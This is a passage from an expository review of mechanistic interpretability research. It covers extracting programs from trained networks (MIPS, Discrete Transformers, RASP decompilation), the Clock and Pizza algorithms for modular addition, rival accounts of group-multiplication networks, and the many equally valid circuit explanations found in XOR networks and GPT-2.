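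Casper ran into the same distinction when he set two public challenges in February 2023. In each, he trained a network to label inputs according to a secret function and asked readers to recover that function. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did so for one network, an image classifier. For the other, a small transformer, they found no pseudocode for the function but made a strong case that finding it would be intractable. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that Casper marked this challenge "solved" with an asterisk. A short program had produced the labels, but the network may have learned to imitate them in some other way, in which case it would not contain that program.

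### Turning recurrent networks into Python

The most direct test of Casper's argument came a year later. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a system that trains a network on a task and then converts it into Python code without human help. MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If *x* is the input, *h* the hidden state and *y* the output, then at step *i*

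*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) and *y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ),

where *f* and *g* are small networks. To extract a program, MIPS has to find out what the hidden state represents and then find formulas for *f* and *g*.

MIPS starts by searching for the simplest network that does the task perfectly, since a smaller network should be easier to convert. It then simplifies the weights, because the same computation can appear in many forms when one set of weights scrambles the hidden state and another unscrambles it. When the task was to add up the last five numbers, the program MIPS extracted without simplifying the weights had five tangled update rules, with constants such as 190 and 480. After simplification, the program passed each number along a row of five variables and added them up.

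MIPS next turns the hidden state into integers or bits. Suppose the state is a single number with observed values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values fit the formula 0.2 + 1.5*k*, with *k* equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then treat the state as the integer *k*. If the states form four clusters, MIPS can instead treat them as the four possible values of two bits. It tries every way of matching clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this part of the method cannot handle many bits.

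Once the states are discrete, MIPS can write *f* and *g* as lookup tables and search for short formulas that reproduce them. For adding two binary numbers, it found a program that stores an output bit and a carry bit. At each position, the program reads the carry and the next digit of each number. The output is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. This is the method people use on paper. Michaud and colleagues then proved, with some manual work, that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test data.

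MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Its results on groups of related tasks show that it reached its limits quickly.

| Task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the last few numbers | Last 2 to last 7 | None tested |
| Add two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running total and give the remainder after division | Division by 3 | Division by 4 to 8 |
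| Report whether the last few bits contain an odd number of ones | Last 2 and last 3 | Last 4 |
| Report the most frequent number so far | None | Numbers from 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 0 to 3 |

MIPS extracted the program for division by 3 but failed to extract the one for division by 4, even though a programmer can turn the first into the second by changing one digit. How hard a program is to write is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to extract.

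Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden state was nearly discrete, but noise put a few wrong entries into the lookup table. A person could guess the intended formula from the table, but MIPS searched for one that also fitted the errors. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in a continuous quantity that MIPS could not turn into integers or bits. The team thought better training and support for decimal numbers would fix many of these cases.

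Michaud and colleagues gave the same 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, with one pair of lists and three attempts for each task. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 of the others. GPT-4 Turbo had far fewer examples than the networks did, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the result is weak evidence about which approach is better today. Michaud and colleagues said their benchmark could never show that MIPS is better than a language model, because language models can write complicated programs that MIPS cannot find.

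MIPS addresses Casper's complaint that people were proposing all the explanations by hand. His complaint about toy tasks still applies, because a person could program every task on the list. The team also wrote the list themselves and dropped any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 52 percent success rate covers only networks that made no errors.

The extracted programs are also only partial translations. Each program follows the network's hidden state from step to step, but MIPS finds the formula for each update from a table of inputs and outputs, so the formula need not resemble the layers inside *f*. In Casper's terms, MIPS translates the network at the level of whole steps and uses induction within each step.

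### Extracting programs from transformers

In a transformer, features may overlap, which makes it hard to find separate quantities to put into formulas. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the network itself, building a "Discrete Transformer" that stores each intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head learns to copy one value from one position, and each small arithmetic unit takes only two inputs. Training starts with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually forces the network to settle on one. Software then tests what each head copies and fits a formula to each arithmetic unit.

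The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched the correct values on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the network less capable, and that some computations may need more layers as the input gets longer.

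They also showed that the design of a network affects which algorithm it learns. When the task was to return the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used the formula *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*). After the researchers removed its arithmetic units, it learned to have an attention head pick out the larger number and copy it. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned the rule

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂ + *x*ₜ.

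When they hid the two previous outputs, it found

*y*ₜ = −*y*ₜ₋₃ + *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁,

which one can derive by applying the usual rule twice. Tests of the outputs cannot tell these two rules apart.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) showed that transformers with the standard design are easy to translate into programs if the programs can be any length. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations resemble those of a transformer. If a simpler linear step can replace a rescaling step between layers, a procedure can convert the weights of a GPT-2-style transformer into a program with exactly the same outputs.

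The program grows exponentially with the number of layers, because the recipe gives each route that information can take through the network its own variable. In a network with four heads per layer, the two starting variables (the token and its position) become 11 after one layer, 56 after two and 281 after three. A head in the fourth layer must then compare 281 variables with 281 others, which makes 78,961 pairs.

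The exact program for a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues reduced it to three by removing parts that made little difference to the output and replacing complicated operations with simple ones where they could. The shortened program counts how often each character occurs and gives the highest score to the most common one. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task also shrank to three lines, from 56. These results suggest that Casper was right to compare interpretation to translation, but that the difficult part is finding a short translation.

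The method worked only on some networks. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program's output matched the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs.

| Type of task | Networks that coped with longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Programs extracted from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
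| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 of 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 of 17 | 9 | 0 |

The researchers think the networks that failed on longer inputs had learned a collection of rules of thumb and contained no short program to extract. If so, better extraction methods would not help. The researchers also doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

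In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for programs of this kind in larger models, including a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. They showed a language model examples of which words an attention head attends to and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They tested the functions on new text and sent the best ones back for one round of corrections. The 1,664 programs for the heads of four models cost about $150, or 9 cents each.

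Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs captured what the heads do by replacing the heads' own attention patterns with those the programs produced. Replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent. The choice of program matters, since programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent when they replaced only 5 to 10 percent of the heads.

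But many of the heads that were easy to replace do very little. They attend mostly to the first word, and in one of the models, up to about a quarter of the heads could be switched off with no more damage than replacing them caused. The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head (this was true for 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2), so many of the programs seem to describe common attention patterns more than the workings of a particular head. They also predict only where a head attends, not what information it copies or what the rest of the network does with it.

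## Modular addition: different networks, different algorithms

Two networks can do the same task perfectly with different algorithms, so an explanation of one may be wrong about the other. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they removed parts of their Discrete Transformer and it learned a different rule. The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

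A programmer can write modular addition in one line, so it is the kind of toy task that Casper complained about. But several teams have studied it closely enough to compare their explanations across hundreds of networks.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it became almost perfect on the other pairs too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

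The algorithm treats addition as rotation around a circle. Let *a* and *b* be the two numbers, *c* a possible answer, and *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is called the frequency.

1. The starting list for each number gives its position on a circle. For *a*, the coordinates are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), so each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two positions, using the identities
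 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
 The result is the position of *a* + *b*. The remainder takes care of itself, because 150 and 37 are a whole number of turns apart and so share a position.
3. The last set of weights compares this position with that of each possible answer:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
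 This equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other answer.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The network needs the last step because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answers 29 and 45 are each eight steps away from 37. At frequency 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so they score 0.998. At frequency 35, they score −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5, and 29 and 45 each get 1.4.

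### The evidence for each step

Nanda and colleagues checked the steps separately.

| Step | What they found |
|---|---|
| Positions on circles | The starting lists consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them |
| Combining the positions | Weighted sums of the neurons' outputs followed cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which explained 93 to 98 percent of their variation |
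| Scoring the answers | Waves of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) at the five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variation in the scores |

They also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. They then replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 percent. This evidence is unusually thorough, partly because the task has few enough inputs to test them all.

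Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and thought larger models would require automation. They got broadly similar results when they changed the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus, so it seemed possible that one laborious analysis could explain a whole family of networks.

### A second algorithm for the same task

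Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small design change could lead to a different algorithm. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can vary with the input, and the other had fixed attention, which always weights both numbers equally. Both networks added perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

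Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda's team had described, which they called the Clock. They called the other network's algorithm the Pizza. Instead of adding the two angles, it takes the midpoint between the two positions, which usually lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

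The second part of this formula is a direction at half the angle of the sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 60 degrees, and doubling that gives 120 degrees, the position of 4. For 8 + 8, the midpoint is at 240 degrees, and doubling that gives 480 degrees, which is also the position of 4. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

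To double the angle, the network can use the approximation

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*.

Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which Zhong and colleagues thought ordinary attention made possible. At each frequency, the two algorithms give answer *c* the following scores:

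Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the Pizza's score makes it unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal.

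The network made up for this by running several copies of the algorithm at once. With only one circle, it was right 32.8 percent of the time. It had three main circles, each with a companion circle on which nearly opposite pairs were close together. With all six circles, it was always right. The companions mattered little by the end of training, when the network was still 99.7 percent accurate without them.

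### Sorting networks by algorithm

Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in the starting list for *a* and in the one for *b*. In the Pizza only the midpoint matters, so the same change to either list has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers:

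distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same difference / spread among all pairs,

where "spread" is the standard deviation of the right answer's score. It is 0 if the difference completely determines the score.

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers then trained many networks with different mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks may have been hybrids, with Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. A network's design did not always determine its algorithm, since after several tries the researchers got a very wide network with fully ordinary attention to learn Pizza. Another network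 with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so an explanation of a single network can become inaccurate as training continues.

These measurements save a lot of work because software can apply them to each new network without anyone repeating the original analysis. But they can only detect algorithms that somebody has already described. Of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly, 34 percent had clearly circular starting lists. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing these in detail for later. The project used 226 days of GPU time, though they expected a replication to need much less.

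The test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may have partly used circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The arrangement also appears in diffusion models, which are better known for generating images. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that they use periodic representations and the same trigonometric identities.

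### Two readings of the same networks

With the Clock and the Pizza, different networks seemed to need different explanations. In a related task, two teams trained networks in the same way but disagreed about what the networks had learned. The task was to combine permutations, or reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and the network is given two of them and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. This task is an example of group multiplication, as is modular addition.

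Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for such tasks. It gives each element *a* (here, each reordering) a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Such a system of matrices is called a representation. The network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, then scores each possible answer *c* by

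tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This is highest when *c* is the right answer, since the three matrices then cancel out. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the algorithm that Nanda's team found is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues reported finding this algorithm in networks of two designs trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-card task from different random starting weights, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. They concluded that networks share general principles, but interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

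In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the five-card experiment and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, neurons track whether the result belongs to a particular set of reorderings, called a coset. One coset contains every reordering that moves the first card to fifth place.

Suppose the network assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. A neuron takes the value of the place where the first reordering puts the card and subtracts the value of the place whose card the second reordering moves to fifth. If these places are the same, the difference is 0 and the card ends up fifth. If the first reordering puts the card in second place but the second reordering moves the card in fourth place to fifth, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4 and another card ends up fifth.

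The neuron outputs zero for negative totals as well, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish a negative total from a total of zero. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would improve if every neuron output the absolute value of its total, even though it had not trained that way. When they made this change, the network's loss fell.

Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted both explanations, and Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the rest. Stander and colleagues wrote that it took extensive effort to understand why the two teams had reached different conclusions. This was for a small network and a task that mathematicians understand very well, while people studying real language models have neither.

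In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues partly reconciled the two accounts. They found that the representations act on small sets of vectors by reordering them. For five cards, one representation reorders five evenly spaced vectors the way a permutation reorders the cards. A neuron built from these vectors shows both the pattern Chughtai's team noticed and the one Stander's team noticed.

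This also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors. The common representation needs five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues thought both earlier explanations were incomplete. Chughtai's team had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and many different choices of weights would fit the description from Stander's team. Wu and colleagues' own explanation also had gaps. When they used it to prove minimum accuracies for 100 networks, they could guarantee at least 95 percent for 45, and they claimed to understand only about half.

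Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They concluded that, in this case, such interventions could provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

### One procedure behind the addition networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to unify the explanations of modular addition in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all follow the same abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people break a calculation into smaller ones when the modulus has suitable factors. For example, 91 is 7 times 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder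 of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but the frequencies can serve roughly the same purpose. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 hardly separates the right answer, 37, from 29 and 45. Frequency 35 easily separates 37 from those two, but hardly separates it from 79 and 108. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of near-equivalents, and the right answer is the only one in every set.

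McCracken and colleagues proved that a network needs few frequencies to do this. Suppose it uses *m* frequencies chosen at random and the modulus is *n*. With a probability of at least *ρ*, the right answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction *δ* of the top score, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1).

For a probability of one half and a lead of one tenth, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and six for a modulus of 1,130. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically with the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks also favoured frequencies that divide the possible answers into exact groups.

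In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether trained networks use the Clock at all. They examined a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published, along with hundreds of new ones. If attention had already added the angles, the signals reaching the neurons at a given frequency should lie on a circle. In both published networks they instead filled a disc, as midpoints do. By this account, the neurons in networks with ordinary attention also start from something like the midpoint and do the rest of the computation. The two papers share most of their authors, so the second is not independent support for the first.

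If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the usual explanation of the Clock networks puts one step in the wrong place. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish their two networks. When they reduced each network to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs of inputs whose difference took certain values, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting such failures requires knowing how the two networks differ, which the abstract procedure leaves out. That procedure is more useful for explaining what addition networks have in common. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

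The abstract procedure therefore applies to more networks but explains less about each one. It does not specify which frequencies a new network uses or which neurons carry them, so researchers still have to find these each time, although software can now do much of that work. McCracken and colleagues also do not know why a network with trainable starting lists or extra layers ends up using only a few frequencies, or how many neurons each frequency needs. They think answering the second question could require a separate paper.

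## An XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

The two teams that studied group multiplication each proposed one explanation and only later found that they disagreed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, instead set out to find every explanation of a single network that would pass the field's usual tests, so they chose a network small enough for a computer to go through the possibilities. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

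Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply the word to explanations, calling them non-identifiable when incompatible explanations all pass the accepted tests. Two explanations are incompatible, in their sense, if they answer the same question under the same rules but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

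The team tested two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for where the network implements it.

### Finding the circuit, then interpreting it

To find circuits, Méloux and colleagues took each possible sub-network, deleted everything outside it and ran what was left. They scored the result by its circuit error:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree / all inputs).

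XOR has four possible inputs. A circuit that always outputs 0 matches the network on two of them, so its error is 0.5. The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, which have an error of 0.

Each perfect circuit then needs an interpretation, which here maps every neuron's activation to 0 or 1 and assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that computes its value from the values of the neurons feeding it. The mapping is consistent if each gate's output matches the value read from its neuron's activation when the network runs.

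The paper lists all 24 consistent mappings for one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and two in the second, R and S. Three of the mappings, translated into statements about the inputs, are as follows.

| Neuron | R reading | S reading | S reading with P and Q swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Not both inputs are 1 | Not both inputs are 1 | Neither input is 1 |
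| Q | Neither input is 1 | Neither input is 1 | Not both inputs are 1 |
| R | The inputs are equal | Both inputs are 1 (unused) | Both inputs are 1 (unused) |
| S | Not both inputs are 1 (unused) | Exactly one input is 1 | Exactly one input is 1 |
| Output | Opposite of R | Copy of S | Copy of S |

P can have two meanings because its activation has three levels. It is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, P means "the inputs are not both 1". If only activations above 0.321 count as 1, P means "neither input is 1". Q follows the same pattern, so the two neurons can swap roles.

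Some of this ambiguity comes from the rule that a neuron must stand for a 0 or a 1. If P and Q could take three values, the description "how many inputs are 1" would cover both meanings. Many of the 24 mappings also differ very little. In the S reading, for example, R's gate could be "not P" or "neither P nor Q". These give different results only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never happens in this circuit. Grouping the mappings by the values they assign to each neuron on the four inputs leaves six groups.

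But some of those six differ in substance. In the R reading, the output depends only on R, and in the S reading it depends only on S. A researcher who wanted to change the network's behaviour would intervene in a different place depending on which reading she believed.

In the main XOR network, the 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent mappings each, or 45,543 in all. This total presumably includes many near-duplicates like the ones above. It excludes interpretations in which several neurons jointly represent one value, because the search did not cover them.

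### Proposing the algorithm, then locating it

For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". To test whether a network uses a formula, they measured the formula's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which scores the same kind of swap as in the "Nobel Peace" example. In both the network and the formula, the swap replaces an intermediate value in a run on one input (the base) with the corresponding value from a run on another (the source).

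Suppose the base is 1,1 and the source is 0,1. The formula normally outputs 0 for 1,1, because "A and B" is true. With the value of "A and B" from the source, which is false, it outputs 1. The network should also output 1 when the neurons that supposedly hold "A and B" take their activations from the run on 0,1. The score is

IIA = base–source pairs on which the outputs match / all base–source pairs.

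XOR has 16 such pairs. A mapping that fails on four of them has an IIA of 75 percent, and a perfect mapping has 100 percent.

In the main network, the team tried only two of the formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each. ("Minimal" means that when one mapping contained another, they counted only one of them.) In the second network, they tried all 56 formulas and found 12 mappings across four of them.

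The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair become identical if 0 and 1 are swapped at the intermediate steps. One pair also includes a redundant check at the end. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a general criterion by which two abstractions differ only by a relabelling if they group the network's internal values in the same way. By that criterion, the second network had two algorithms, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about where in the network they were. For instance, either of two first-layer neurons could hold "A or B".

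### Why rival explanations add to the cost

The XOR results illustrate the many-to-many mapping between circuits and algorithms that critics complain about. Because of this mapping, identifying one does not determine the other.

All these explanations already score perfectly on every input, so ruling any of them out takes a different kind of test. If each new test eliminated one of the 45,543 circuit interpretations, it would take 45,542 tests to leave just one, whereas 16 would be enough if each test eliminated half. But to get close to 16, a researcher has to know the rival interpretations and design experiments for which they predict different results. This is possible for XOR because a computer can list the interpretations, but not for a large network, where even finding the circuits can be intractable.

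A further test may also eliminate every candidate. In the circuit above, a researcher could change R while holding S fixed, then change S while holding R fixed. If the output depends on both neurons, the R reading and the S reading are both wrong.

### How the number grows

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained on XOR and similar logic gates. The median number of explanations rose steeply as the hidden layers got wider.

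| Strategy | 2 neurons per hidden layer | 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Propose the algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

The wider network has four times as many connections, 40 instead of 10, but about 24,000 times as many circuit interpretations. This is an undercount because the team searched only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

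The team trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six gates at once, expecting that a network learning more gates would have less spare capacity for each. The number of explanations fell as gates were added, but did not change significantly beyond four. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had multiple explanations, so training does not create the problem.

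To test whether the problem also occurs in a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and an output. They could not search all of it, so they searched only the narrow part at the end and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

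This shows that a large network can have many valid circuits. But the team searched only one part of the network, which they had made about as small as the XOR network so that they could search it. All 3,209 circuits could share the same first part, where most of the digit recognition presumably happens. The test also did not cover interpretations, so it does not show how many algorithms would fit.

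### Evidence from language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. In their main task, the model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to" with the right name, "Ann". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With everything else in the model set to zero, each circuit still scored the right name above the wrong one every time.

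After 20 searches of this kind, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits, compared with 20 connections without the penalty. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections that was right 86.7 percent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left it at least 99.8 percent accurate, so none was individually necessary, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 percent.

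Chen and colleagues explain this mathematically. If each connection adds a small amount to the final score, a circuit's score is roughly a sum over its connections. The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of connections, so many different circuits must have almost the same sum. These circuits will give the same answer as long as the right name is comfortably ahead.

The result depends partly on a lenient test, since a circuit only has to score one name above another, which is much easier than matching the model's full output. A stricter test reduces the ambiguity considerably but doesn't remove it. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4 percent when they only had to do the task and 34 percent when they had to match the full output.

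Some of the variety may also come from treating different computations as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore groups examples by how the model seems to process them, then looks for one circuit per group. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues banned the three-connection circuit, they could not find good circuits for the whole task, but they could after splitting the sentences by the order of the names.

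Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some circuits came from sequences of common tokens and others from rare ones. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also worked. The team's method did detect a real difference when they tested it on small transformers that used two separate rules.

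This is more encouraging for interpretability than the XOR counts, because a researcher who picks any of these circuits may still find the right algorithm. But Bayat Makou and colleagues showed only that the circuits are interchangeable, and did not check whether several algorithms would fit the shared core.

More recent models can also have different sets of neurons that each explain the same behavior. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons often made a model stop at the first step and answer "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing all 12 activations changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, replacing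 either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less confident and on 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming, but it makes sense because there are more ways to change a close decision.

### Doing without a unique explanation

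One reply is that explanations do not have to be unique if they let people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues take this seriously and point out that classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison works only if the rival explanations give the same answer to whatever the user wants to know. The R reading and the S reading predict the same outputs for the undisturbed network, so either is good enough for predicting XOR. But they predict different results if someone changes R, and Geiger and colleagues count answering such "what if" questions as part of explaining a computation. Large networks also receive inputs that nobody has tested, and explanations that have fit equally well so far may differ on those. Someone relying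 on an explanation to rule out dangerous behaviour would need to know that its rivals rule it out too.

### Preferring the simplest

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that doing so still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it uses one extra neuron.

The meaning of "simplest" is also unclear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation with three neurons and long rules could be simpler by the first measure than one with five neurons and short rules, but more complex by the second. They also recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning no small edit would improve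 the balance between accuracy and complexity. Several very different explanations could meet that standard, because it compares each one only with slightly edited versions of itself.

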